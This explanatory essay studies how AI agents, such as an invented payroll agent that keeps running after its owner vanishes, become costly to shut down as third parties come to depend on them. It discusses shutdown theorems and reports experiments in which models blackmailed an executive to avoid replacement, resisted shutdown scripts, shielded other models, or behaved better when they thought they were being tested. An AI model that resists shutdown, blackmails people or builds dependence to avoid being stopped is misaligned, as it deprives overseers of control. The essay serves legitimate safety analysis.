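# AI agents that make themselves costly to stop by building up third-party dependence

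## What the problem is

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. When an agent runs payroll, holds contracts or checks logins, people who had no part in setting it up come to rely on it, and they lose that service if it is switched off. This can make it hard to decide to stop the agent, even if its off switch works and nobody intended people to become dependent on it. The agent, or the people who rely on it, can then argue that it has a duty to keep running.

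A hypothetical payroll agent calculates wages and sends payments for 20 firms, all on monthly terms. On day 0 its owner becomes unreachable. Without instructions to stop or continue, the agent keeps running and accepting customers. By day 180 it serves 200 firms and also runs the login system of two clinics. Forty of the firms have two-year contracts, all signed after day 0, which expire between day 730 and day 910. When someone then asks the agent to stop, it answers that people would go unpaid and the clinics would have to turn patients away.

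Everything in that answer may be true. The agent has not lied, and it has not hidden or disabled anything, but the person asking still has to decide what to do about the next payday.

### Agents, principals and dependants

*The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, distinguishes an agent from an ordinary chatbot by its tools. An agent has direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions that a chatbot would only describe. Autonomy ranges from tools that propose steps for a human to approve one by one to systems that run continuously and that a human can at most override. The invented payroll agent is at the high end of this range, and nobody has been overriding it since day 0.

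The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts and who may instruct or stop it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the word from the common law of agency, under which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under her control. That law recognises only people, organisations, governments and other bodies that can hold rights, so software is an agent only by analogy. Kolt notes that a human agent's authority can lapse without anyone revoking it, once the agent should realise from the circumstances that the principal would no longer consent. For example, a bookkeeper who had heard nothing from her employer for six months would have good reason to wonder whether she could still sign two-year contracts in his name. The invented payroll agent will check whether its authority has lapsed only if someone designed it to.

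A dependant is a third party (a customer, employee, supplier, patient or user) who would lose something if the agent stopped. In the invented case, the dependants include the 200 firms, their employees and the clinics' patients, most of whom have probably never heard of the agent. A halt occurs when the agent, its principal, a host or an authority ends the agent's activity. The halting cost is the total loss that dependants would suffer from a halt with a stated notice period. Notice matters because a firm that hears of the halt on payday is much worse off than one that hears a month earlier. How much worse depends on its replacement time, the number of days it needs to get the same service elsewhere.

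### How an agent outlasts its supervision

An agent can keep running after it loses its owner. Hu and Fangting (2026) explain why in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents on blockchains. In the paper, principals die, lose the keys that control the agent, or belong to a collective that falls apart as its members lose interest. Nothing in the software marks the change, but no one is left to do the principal's unnoticed work of monitoring the agent for drift in its behaviour and correcting it.

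An agent can keep itself running by earning money. Hu and Fangting describe agents that earn fees and spend them on their own computing and storage. One real example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to cover their running costs and breed successors. Blockchain agents are an extreme case because their infrastructure is designed so that nobody can shut them down, whereas a host can switch off the invented payroll agent at any time. But an agent on ordinary hosting can also pay its own bills. As long as customers' fees cover them, the host never has an unpaid invoice that would lead it to ask who is in charge.

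Legal writers have noticed the gap and disagree about how to fill it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that when an owner dies and the agent keeps operating, the usual arrangement, in which an owner or guardian answers for the system, collapses entirely. It counts this as a reason to give the AI some default legal status of its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite. Under its scheme, an agent cut off from its principal loses its authority when its credential expires or when it has gone too long without checking in, and every system in the scheme then refuses to deal with it. This in effect enforces a contact interval, the longest time an agent may run without confirmation from a principal. With a 30-day contact interval, the invented payroll agent would have lost its authority while serving about 29 firms (again assuming steady growth), and there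 would have been far less to argue about. But the scheme binds only its members, so a bank outside it would go on accepting the agent's payment orders.

### Three cases that look alike from outside

The facts of the invented example are compatible with at least three different stories about why the dependence grew.

Third parties can come to depend on an agent as a by-product of its useful work, without anyone, including the agent, aiming for growth. For example, an agent's only instruction might be to run payroll accurately for any firm that asks. Satisfied firms recommend it to others, and some ask for longer contracts. Two clinics that already use it for wages ask it to manage staff logins too, because it already has the staff list.

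In another, the instruction is to increase revenue. A two-year contract is worth more than a monthly one, and a login system brings in a new fee, so the agent pursues both. It need not represent the possibility of being stopped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the general mechanism, starting from the economists Jensen and Meckling, who in 1976 analysed what a principal loses when an agent's interests or information differ from the principal's. On this account, an artificial agent has no interests of its own, such as a taste for leisure, perquisites or empire. It still diverges from what the principal wants, because nobody can specify an objective completely and the agent optimises the written version. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. An owner who wrote "grow revenue" probably did not intend the agent to bind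 40 firms for two years while he was missing.

In the third explanation, which people who worry about AI tend to favor, the agent takes on the clinics because guarding their logins makes it harder for anyone to order it shut down. They worry because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it is still running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out that argument step by step. The claim that such agents are likely to avoid shutdown is stronger than the claim that self-preservation would raise their chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations. The stronger claim also needs an account of how an agent with several goals weighs them when they conflict. For example, a hypothetical payroll agent that also has the goal of obeying its owner might rank obedience above staying on. The third explanation is therefore possible, but the usefulness of staying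 on isn't enough to establish it.

In another variant, the agent treats staying on as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could arise even when the human wants the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are then useful, and an agent that mistakenly treats those steps as rewarding in themselves has an incentive to stay on and keep taking them. A payroll agent of this kind would keep preparing to transfer the service, with its data and access, to a provider that could replace it, but would never complete the handover.

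These stories overlap. An agent has to keep running to earn revenue, so one with a revenue objective and enough foresight could move from the second story to the third without any change in its instructions. A customer list would look the same in all of them. This is a reason to define self-perpetuation by its effect, as conduct that keeps the agent running beyond what its task or its dependants require, whether or not the agent intends it.

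The agent's reasons make no difference to an employee waiting for wages, but they affect what a host or auditor should expect next. An agent that only does useful work has nothing to lose from a handover. An agent with a revenue objective may well cooperate with an inspection, but it could lose revenue under a growth freeze, which bans new customers, longer terms and new roles while existing commitments are served. An agent that sought dependence as protection could lose that protection through either a handover or a growth freeze, so its own estimate of how badly a halt would hurt people deserves less trust.

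### A switch that works

Kolt gives two reasons why terminating an AI agent might fail. The agent may be able to resist, or termination may be too costly because people have deployed the agent where a lot depends on it. Most of the technical literature on shutdown concerns resistance, in which systems sabotage or evade an off switch or persuade people not to use it. The invented payroll agent illustrates the second reason.

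Perez explains why an agent's technical means of resisting a shutdown are limited. A language model only produces output, and a surrounding program turns that output into an email or a bank transfer. The program is conventional software, so whoever controls its permissions can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes. Perez does not consider the matter settled, though. He also discusses agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and he argues for controls that an agent cannot alter. If the host of the hypothetical payroll agent revoked its credentials, the agent would stop, but harm to 200 firms and two clinics would follow.

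Some older technologies are also dangerous to stop suddenly. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with little danger, with a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. American workplace safety law requires that even a court-ordered shutdown of a dangerous operation proceed "in a safe and orderly manner". Stopping a train also takes coordination, because it affects the trains behind it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but, as Perez complains, it does not define that state. Payroll can be stopped fairly safely after all wages have gone out and before the next payday. By contrast, it is hard to name a safe state for a clinic's login system that does not include a replacement.

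An agent differs from the chemical plant in two ways. First, the people who depend on it can switch to something else. With enough notice, a firm can find another payroll provider, and stopping the agent then does it almost no harm, whereas no amount of notice makes a reactor safe to switch off abruptly. Second, an agent can sign up new customers and argue to its operator that stopping it would hurt people, which a reactor can't do.

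The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in a warning cited by both Perez and Kolt, says that AI agents could end up like space junk unless somebody settles "under what authority to turn them off". In the invented payroll example, nobody can reach the only person with clear authority to turn the agent off.

### Where the idea comes from

The first of three sources to describe dependence as an obstacle to stopping AI is a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can't we just unplug it?*. It grew out of a question that British Foreign Office officials put to its author, and it deliberately sets aside whether an AI would want to avoid shutdown in order to ask what makes a system hard to unplug at all. The post calls this "un-unpluggability" and lists six properties that contribute to it:

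- rapidity (the system gains power faster than people can react)
- imperceptibility (people fail to notice its power or its harmful ends)
- robustness (it has no single point of failure)
- dependence
- defence (it can deter or repel attempts to disable it)
- expansionism (it replicates or grows)

Any one of them can be enough. The entry on dependence starts from the phrase "too big to fail" and makes two points. The first is that unplugging an agent is less attractive when it would damage other valuable things. The second is political: those things are valuable to someone, who then has a reason to oppose the halt. Whether "we" can unplug the agent therefore depends on who "we" are. In the invented payroll example, two hundred firms with wages to pay may defend the agent more effectively than it could defend itself.

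The post also predicts that the earliest pressure against unplugging AI systems would come from this sort of collateral damage, and perhaps as much from emotional attachment as from economic need. It offers analogies but no measurements, and its author describes little of it as novel. Its main contribution is to treat dependence separately from the question of what the AI wants.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) addresses the opposite problem, in which users depend on a service that can stop too easily. It describes users as materially dependent when giving up the assistant would be practically as well as emotionally difficult. For example, a visually impaired person decides not to register for a healthcare programme that would help them get around a city, because the assistant already does this and seems likely to continue. The developer has made no commitment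 to keep providing the assistant, however, and may discontinue it because the market or regulations change. The paper also cites a real case from early 2023, when Luka distressed users by withdrawing certain features from its Replika companion chatbots. It concludes that developers of such assistants plausibly owe users care, including steps to limit the harm if the service has to end.

The clinics that depend on the invented payroll agent are in a similar position to the visually impaired user. But the duty that Gabriel and colleagues describe is to soften the effects of ending a service, and it falls on a developer who is there to carry it out. A further argument is needed to show that the agent has a duty to continue, and the payroll agent doesn't give one when it replies to the request to stop.

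*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a failure-mode analysis of how protective barriers could give way one after another. It concerns civilisation-scale catastrophe, but its discussion of off switches applies at any scale. The belief that people can simply switch a system off assumes that they can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last assumption but not the other two. An organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to order a halt because it has no workable alternative.

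Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how often this happens, and they do not think it inevitable. Independent fallback systems, tested transition procedures, and staff who still know how to do the work by hand all reduce the pressure.

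## Why an agent builds up dependence, with or without intent

Anyone who can stop an agent is choosing between two losses. If the agent keeps running, it may do harm. Write p for the probability that it is harmful and H for the size of that harm, and the expected loss from leaving it on is p times H. If the agent stops, its dependants lose C, the halting cost, whether or not the agent was harmful. Someone who wants the smaller total loss should therefore stop the agent when pH is greater than C. Dividing by H gives the probability above which a halt is worthwhile:

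p* = C/H

In the invented payroll example, suppose a harmful agent would do $2 million of damage, perhaps by sending wages to the wrong accounts. On day 0 a halt would cost dependants $20,000, so p* is 1%. By day 180 a halt would cost them $480,000, so p* is 24%. A host who is 20% sure that something is wrong expects $400,000 of harm from leaving the agent on. That is twenty times the cost of a halt on day 0 but less than the cost on day 180, when a host who applies the rule correctly will leave the agent running. The higher halting cost protects the agent from being stopped, even though the agent has not tampered with the switch.

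By day 180, an auditor also needs much stronger evidence to justify halting the agent. Suppose the auditor initially sees a 0.5% chance that the agent is harmful. On day 0, a warning sign about twice as common among harmful agents as among harmless ones would justify a halt. On day 180, the sign would have to be about 63 times as common among harmful agents, and few entries in a payment log are likely to be evidence that strong.

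These figures hold H fixed, which probably exaggerates the effect. An agent that pays 200 firms can do more damage than one that pays 20, and if H had also grown 24-fold, to $48 million, p* would still be 1%. Dependence protects an agent only to the extent that C grows faster than H. This can happen without intent. For example, a bank may cap what the agent can send in a day, which limits H, while each new login adds to C. If C ever exceeded H, this rule wouldn't justify an immediate halt even if the agent were certain to be harmful, and the host would first have to reduce C by giving notice or arranging a handover.

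### When staying on serves the goal

C may rise because the agent benefits from it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The standard illustration, in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so avoiding being unplugged becomes a subgoal, even though nobody gave the robot the goal of surviving.

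Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many agents with different final goals are likely to share intermediate aims such as self-preservation, which he called instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because failing to file would get in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An agent can likewise have a reason to keep running without feeling any urge to, but only if its goal extends into the future. An agent told to pay this Friday's wages and then finish has little reason to keep running next month, whereas one told to run payroll for any firm that asks will always have more wages to pay.

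In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were random. He found a bias towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance. A two-year contract leaves less to chance than a monthly one, so the second bias might favour long commitments even in an agent with no particular concern about shutdown. This application goes beyond what Gallow set out to show.

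An agent with a reason to keep running would take on a clinic's login system to make itself harder to stop only if it also recognized that it could be halted, predicted that people would hesitate to stop something others need, and judged the clinic worth taking on for that reason. A system that can negotiate two-year contracts could plausibly work this out, but that isn't evidence that any system has.

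### What the shutdown theorems assume and prove

Thornley (2024) makes the argument precise in *The shutdown problem*. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He treats the agent as if it had beliefs and preferences, but claims only that it behaves that way.

In the basic setting, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, and it then expects a press with probability g. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause the press, which raises it to h. The choice affects nothing else about the future. The First Theorem then makes six assumptions about the agent:

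- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the results.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

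An agent that meets all six conditions and prefers the future in which nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press. Suppose the chance of a press is 30% if the agent leaves the button alone (g) and 10% if it interferes (f). Interfering then raises its chance of getting the future it prefers from 70% to 90%. Since the agent attaches no importance to the interference itself, it compares only those chances, and so it interferes. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers the future with the press will try to cause it.

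An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows why that is difficult for a useful agent. It adds the assumption of completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts in a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer for a given length of run. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one. With zero to five facts in each run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

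The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. An agent patient enough to be useful should prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. It would therefore also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the next step, if it could then discover 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, and people generally want patient agents because most worthwhile tasks take time.

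None of this shows that any existing agent meets the theorems' conditions. But to be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, a designer has to be sure that the agent violates at least one of them. Thornley examines the conditions and finds none for which it is clear both that a useful agent could be trained to violate it and that doing so would help.

### Influence that a ban on tampering misses

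The person at the button is less likely to press it when they have more to lose by doing so. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some incident will push the host's suspicion of the hypothetical payroll agent above 1%, and a 10% chance that one will push it above 24%. Then the growth in C from $20,000 to $480,000 lowers the probability of a halt from 30% to 10%, the same reduction that interfering with the button produced in the numerical example above.

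The First Theorem doesn't fit this case exactly, because in its setting interference changes only the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, whereas a clinic also pays the agent a monthly fee. This difference makes the problem worse. Thornley considers whether agents might leave the button alone because tampering takes time and computing power that they could use to pursue their goals, and he concludes from the Third Theorem that this restraint is unreliable. An agent that builds up dependence lacks even that restraint, because its customers pay it for the work that makes them dependent.

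The other restraint Thornley considers is a trained aversion to manipulating the shutdown button. If a developer penalised an agent in training for blocking someone's access to the button, the agent might learn to avoid only that method. It could still hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against a halt, make threats, build a decoy button or get other agents to help. No simple formula seems to define manipulation, so nobody can be confident that the aversion will extend to methods missing from the training. Thornley's examples don't include making third parties dependent, which fits awkwardly among them because it is usually just good service.

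A rule such as "never disable, block or evade the off switch" would still let the payroll agent take on the clinics. A broader rule against anything that makes a halt less likely would forbid that, but it would also forbid paying wages accurately, because reliable service leads firms to depend on the agent. To cover this kind of influence without banning useful work, a rule would have to limit the amount of dependence directly.

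### What the 2026 reply disputes

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* disputes the inference to what it calls Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty from results like Thornley's proofs and the resistance to shutdown that some current models show in some situations. Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty is the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request. The paper does not challenge the proofs themselves, and it treats the resistance as hard to deny.

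Its main objection is that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has requested a shutdown, and a request can change those preferences. A dog that would rather eat something foul may still prefer to drop it when told to. A shutdown request gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. And if the agent gives any weight to people's wishes, it will no longer be indifferent between obeying and interfering, so it violates the third assumption on the list. To establish Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty, a defender would have to show that agents are likely to be badly confused about human wishes, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. That is much harder than showing that agents will sometimes fail to do what people want.

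This seems right as far as it goes, but it is less reassuring about dependence than about open resistance. The cost of halting the invented payroll agent grew between day 0 and day 180, when nobody asked it to stop. An agent that would obey any request to stop at once could still have made such requests less likely. The paper's definition of good shutdown behaviour rules out trying to prevent a request, but an agent that signs up clinics for the fee isn't trying to prevent anything. In addition, the dispute is about existential catastrophe, which is far more serious than $2 million of misdirected wages.

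If people ask the payroll agent to stop only when they put the probability of harm above p* = C/H, a request on day 180 means that somebody puts it above 24%, whereas on day 0 it would have meant only that they put it above 1%. An agent that learns from requests should therefore take a request more seriously when stopping would do more damage, as long as the person knew about the damage. Telling them about the unpaid wages and the clinics is helpful if they didn't know. If they then ask again, those consequences are no longer a reason to think they have made a mistake.

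### Revenue, retention and selection

One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, while still doing as well as possible within a run of any given length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that such an agent gives up a lot of performance, since it won't extend its run even when the extra time would be very valuable. This training also wouldn't prevent all dependence, because it only removes a motive for staying on. A payroll agent with a revenue target would still sign the clinics if their fees arrived within the run.

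A revenue target also favours two-year contracts, especially when monthly customers leave often. Suppose 5% of the invented agent's monthly customers leave each month. Over two years, a monthly customer pays about 14 monthly fees on average, while a customer on a two-year contract pays 24. Firms that sign the longer contract also have less reason to keep track of other providers. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether the instruction carries implicit limits. A limit on how many people may come to rely on the business would be easy to leave out, because it has nothing to do with whether the agent makes the money.

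A target for customer retention is probably more dangerous than one for revenue. Customers may stay because the service is good or because leaving is difficult, and the agent's owner could not tell which from the retention score alone. An agent could improve its score by making fewer payroll errors, or by storing wage rules in a format that no other provider can read, which lengthens replacement times and so raises C directly.

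Selection can make hard-to-stop agents more common even if no agent tends to become harder to stop. Imagine 1,000 payroll agents whose owners have disappeared. Half happen to be easy to stop because their customers could switch within a day, and half happen to be hard to stop because they run something like a clinic's login system. Each month, hosts review them all and stop 10% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones, because they need stronger suspicion to justify stopping a hard one. After a year, about 141 easy agents and 392 hard ones remain, so the hard ones' share has risen from 50% to 74%. After two years it is 89%, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

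An auditor who saw only the surviving agents could easily conclude that agents seek out dependants to protect themselves. The survivors may also be more likely than average to be harmful. Hosts will have removed agents that were easy to stop at the first sign of trouble, but an agent that is 10% likely to be harmful stays on if its threshold for being stopped is 24%. Long survival is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour when the halting cost is high. This selection effect compounds if operators copy the set-ups that last longest, but disappears if hosts stop every agent that exceeds its contact interval, whatever the halting cost, since survival then no longer depends on C.

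### Managers who are costly to replace

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes a closely related mechanism among company managers. It argues that managers spend their firms' money on assets that are worth more under them than under anyone else, because this makes them expensive to replace. One of its examples is a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can figure out.

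In their model, an incumbent with ability a invests an amount I, at a cost of k per unit. The firm is then worth a·B(I) − k·I, where B(I) is the profit per unit of ability and rises with I, but more and more slowly. A successor has a lower ability, a′, in this line of business and inherits the investment without being able to undo it. By the time the board considers replacing the incumbent, the money has been spent, so the board compares only the profits, which differ by (a − a′)·B(I). A wider gap lets the incumbent demand more pay or freedom. The board fires him only if a successor would do better by more than a certain margin, which is large when the board is lenient.

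Shareholders want the manager to stop investing where one more unit earns exactly what it costs, at a·B′(I) = k. Investing slightly more than that costs the firm almost nothing but still widens the gap between what the assets earn under him and what they would earn under a successor, so a manager who owns few shares keeps going. For example, suppose a railroad's chief executive owns 1% of its shares and spends an extra $1 million on track that will return $900,000 under him and $700,000 under a successor. Shareholders lose $100,000, of which his own share is $1,000. The gap widens by $200,000, and if he can turn a tenth of that into pay, he gains about $20,000. In the basic model, only his shareholding limits this overinvestment.

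The investment has to be hard to reverse. Shleifer and Vishny point out that hiring workers does little to entrench a manager, because a successor can fire them. A specialised plant that would sell only at a heavy loss entrenches the manager far more. By this test, firms that could move their payroll elsewhere in a day give the invented agent little protection, however many there are. The clinics' logins and any wage rules that exist only in the agent's own format give it much more. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) apply entrenchment to a divisional manager who acts to make the sale of her division less likely. For an agent, the equivalent would be making a handover less likely.

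Copying can remove the gap between a and a′ on which the comparison depends. Unlike the railroad executive's successor, a second copy of the payroll software has exactly the same ability as the original. If the host can start that copy under a new principal, with the same data and credentials, it loses very little by replacing the agent. Only things the copy lacks, such as access rights, contracts in the original's name and customer records, can entrench the original. However, a copy doesn't help a host who suspects the software itself, because the copy would have the same fault. As Bostrom notes, software that can duplicate itself need not place much importance on preserving one particular copy. An agent might therefore give up an instance readily and still resist the end of the service.

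### Suppliers who can raise the price

The hold-up problem can arise after one party makes an investment that is useful only in its relationship with another. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes the problem. Suppose a firm spends $3,000 connecting its records to a payroll provider and would have to spend the same again to switch. The provider can now raise its charges by almost $3,000 in total before the firm is better off leaving. Competition would have prevented this before the firm committed itself. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) returns to the problem using the case of General Motors and its car-body supplier, Fisher Body. The remedies in the 1978 paper include buying the supplier, owning the asset jointly, and making contracts that are costly to break.

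An agent that answers a halt request by listing the people who would suffer is in a similar bargaining position, except that it gets continued operation instead of a higher price. A firm that fears a hold-up can protect itself in advance by investing less or insisting on better terms. But the payroll agent's dependants include employees and patients who made no such choice, and the host, who must decide whether to halt it, may have invested nothing.

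Ownership is a much cheaper remedy for dependence when the thing depended on can be copied. A car maker that fears its supplier must build or buy a factory, whereas a clinic might only need the right to run its own copy of the login software, provided that it can also get its data out. But copying also makes dependence easier to create. A parts supplier can serve only as many customers as its factories allow, while copies of one agent could connect to thousands of clinics at once, each of which would then find it harder to leave.

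### Contractors who spread the work

Military contractors can make a weapons programme hard to cancel by spreading subcontracts across many electoral districts. Legislators who doubt the weapon is worth its price then know that cancelling it would put some of their own voters out of work. Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, called this "political engineering". It is closer to the payroll example than entrenchment or hold-up is, because the people who would lose from a halt are third parties, not the contractor or the official who decides.

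Political engineering depends on how C is distributed as well as how large it is. If one large company stood to lose the whole $480,000, the host could negotiate with it and perhaps compensate it. When the loss falls on 200 firms and two clinics, the host may hear from all of them, and possibly from their employees, patients and local newspapers. An official who wants to avoid complaints will then act as if C were larger than it is. The agent need not have planned this. Firms in many towns might sign up because the service is good, just as a weapons programme with widely spread suppliers might outlast others even if its contractors had given no thought to politics.

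A weapons programme's subcontractor gives a district jobs that it loses if the programme ends. Payroll software can run anywhere, and a firm mostly wants its wages to go out on time, so it has little reason to defend the original agent if another copy or provider can take over before payday. The agent's support may therefore be much weaker than a weapons programme's, as long as the replacement is ready before anyone announces the halt. But an agent can add customers in every district at almost no cost, while a contractor that spreads its work has to pay for more sites than it needs and for coordinating them.

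## What tests and real deployments show so far

An agent can use dependence as protection only if it is willing to prevent a halt and able to take on lasting commitments. Other people must also rely on it enough to object when someone tries to stop it, and their objections must affect the decision. There is some evidence for each condition, but it comes from different systems. The models that interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests had no customers. Hardly anyone depends on the agents that have recruited staff and arranged contracts. The clearest case of users getting a halt reversed involves a chatbot that had no contracts.

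### Models that interfere with a shutdown

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at simulated companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Some models did so even when they faced replacement but no conflict with their assigned goal. In a control version with neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, none did.

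An agent doing ordinary office work would probably behave this way much less often, because Anthropic built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. But a model that recognises tests may look safer in them than it is. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test.

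Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so its rates are not a guide to how current agents behave. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a summary in which Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time. Anthropic also pointed out that its blackmail scenario let the model prevent something imminent, and that one could imagine models acting much earlier, against people who posed no immediate threat. Taking on a clinic's logins to make a future halt less likely would be an example of such early action, though far milder than blackmail, and the scenario didn't test for it.

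Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested something closer to an ordinary off switch. They gave 13 models a series of short problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In more than 100,000 runs, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted. The highest resistance rate was 97%, even when the instructions explicitly told models not to interfere.

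However, the models differed a lot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than in the user's message. A settled aversion to being off would presumably not depend on where the instruction appeared. It seems more likely that many of these models were trying to finish the problems and gave the shutdown instruction too little weight. In a follow-up in early 2026, Palisade let a language model control a robot dog, and in some trials the model interfered with the dog's shutdown button.

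*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also distinguishes three easily confused claims. The weakest is that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. A stronger one is that some future models will probably do so unless people intervene substantially, and the strongest is that they will do so when continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results mainly support the weakest claim. The worry that an agent will build up dependence as protection requires a separate claim about planning. A model that already knows a shutdown is coming can interfere with the shutdown script in a few seconds, but an agent that signs up clinics as protection has to anticipate being stopped months before anyone proposes it.

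Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported in April 2026 that seven models acted, without being asked, to prevent other models from being shut down. A model might therefore obstruct a shutdown for reasons other than wanting to stay on itself. But the models were protecting other AI systems, which doesn't show that they would do the same for people waiting for their wages. The more immediate concern for hosts is that asking one AI agent to estimate the cost of halting another may produce an inflated figure.

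### Harm to others as a reason not to stop

None of these experiments varied how much harm the model was told bystanders would suffer if it stopped. That comparison is the most relevant one for the hypothetical payroll agent, which responds to a request to stop by describing unpaid wages and patients turned away.

In one Anthropic scenario, the executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room and would die without help. Most of the models were willing to take an action that left him there. But in that scenario, the model's effort to avoid replacement caused the harm, so concern for people would have led it to accept replacement. In the payroll case, concern for people and a wish to keep running would both lead the agent to object to a halt, so an observer can't tell which one caused the objection.

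An experiment could test whether an agent resists being stopped out of concern for its dependants by giving it the same order to stop and changing only the consequences for other people. A hypothetical payroll agent might have no customers in one version, 200 firms with wages due the next day in another, and in a third the same 200 firms plus another provider ready to take over before payday. If the agent resists only when wages would go unpaid, concern for its dependants is a good explanation. If it resists just as often when the replacement is ready, that explanation fails. The experimenters would also have to distinguish resisting from reporting, since an agent that mentions the unpaid wages and then stops has done what a host should want.

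That experiment would still start with the customers in place. To test whether an agent acquires dependants for protection, experimenters would have to let it choose its work first, over a longer simulated period, and tell it in half the runs that someone will later review whether to keep it. Suppose the agent takes on hard-to-replace roles, such as managing clinic logins, in 30% of the runs without a review and 60% of the runs with one. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points only one time in 20, so a gap of 30 points would be strong evidence that the prospect of a halt affected which roles it took. It wouldn't prove that the agent wanted protection, because the agent might also take on important work to impress the reviewer. A version in which the reviewer sees the quality of the agent's work but not its customer list would help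 rule this out.

### A shop with a three-year lease

Tests of this kind use simulated companies, but a few agents have run real ones. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, studies how agents behave when they control real money. In spring 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in the city's Cow Hollow district, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Andon Labs asked it to set up a profitable shop and gave it internet access, a company card and a budget of $100,000. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a muralist and recruited staff, whom Andon Labs legally employs. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports two employees, while SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees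 Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports three.

The shop's largest known commitment is its three-year lease. Observer reports a rent of $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the full term. Luna's entire budget would cover only about 13 months of the rent. The lease seems at first to resemble the invented payroll agent's two-year contracts, because it could easily outlast Luna's money.

But Backlund said that he and his co-founder, Petersson, signed the lease themselves, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Andon Labs therefore owes the rent whether or not Luna is running, and the landlord would lose nothing if the company replaced Luna with a human manager. The lease adds nothing to the halting cost, and an auditor who counted every contract connected with an agent's business could easily overstate that cost. It depends on which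 contracts would fail if the agent stopped, and who would bear the loss.

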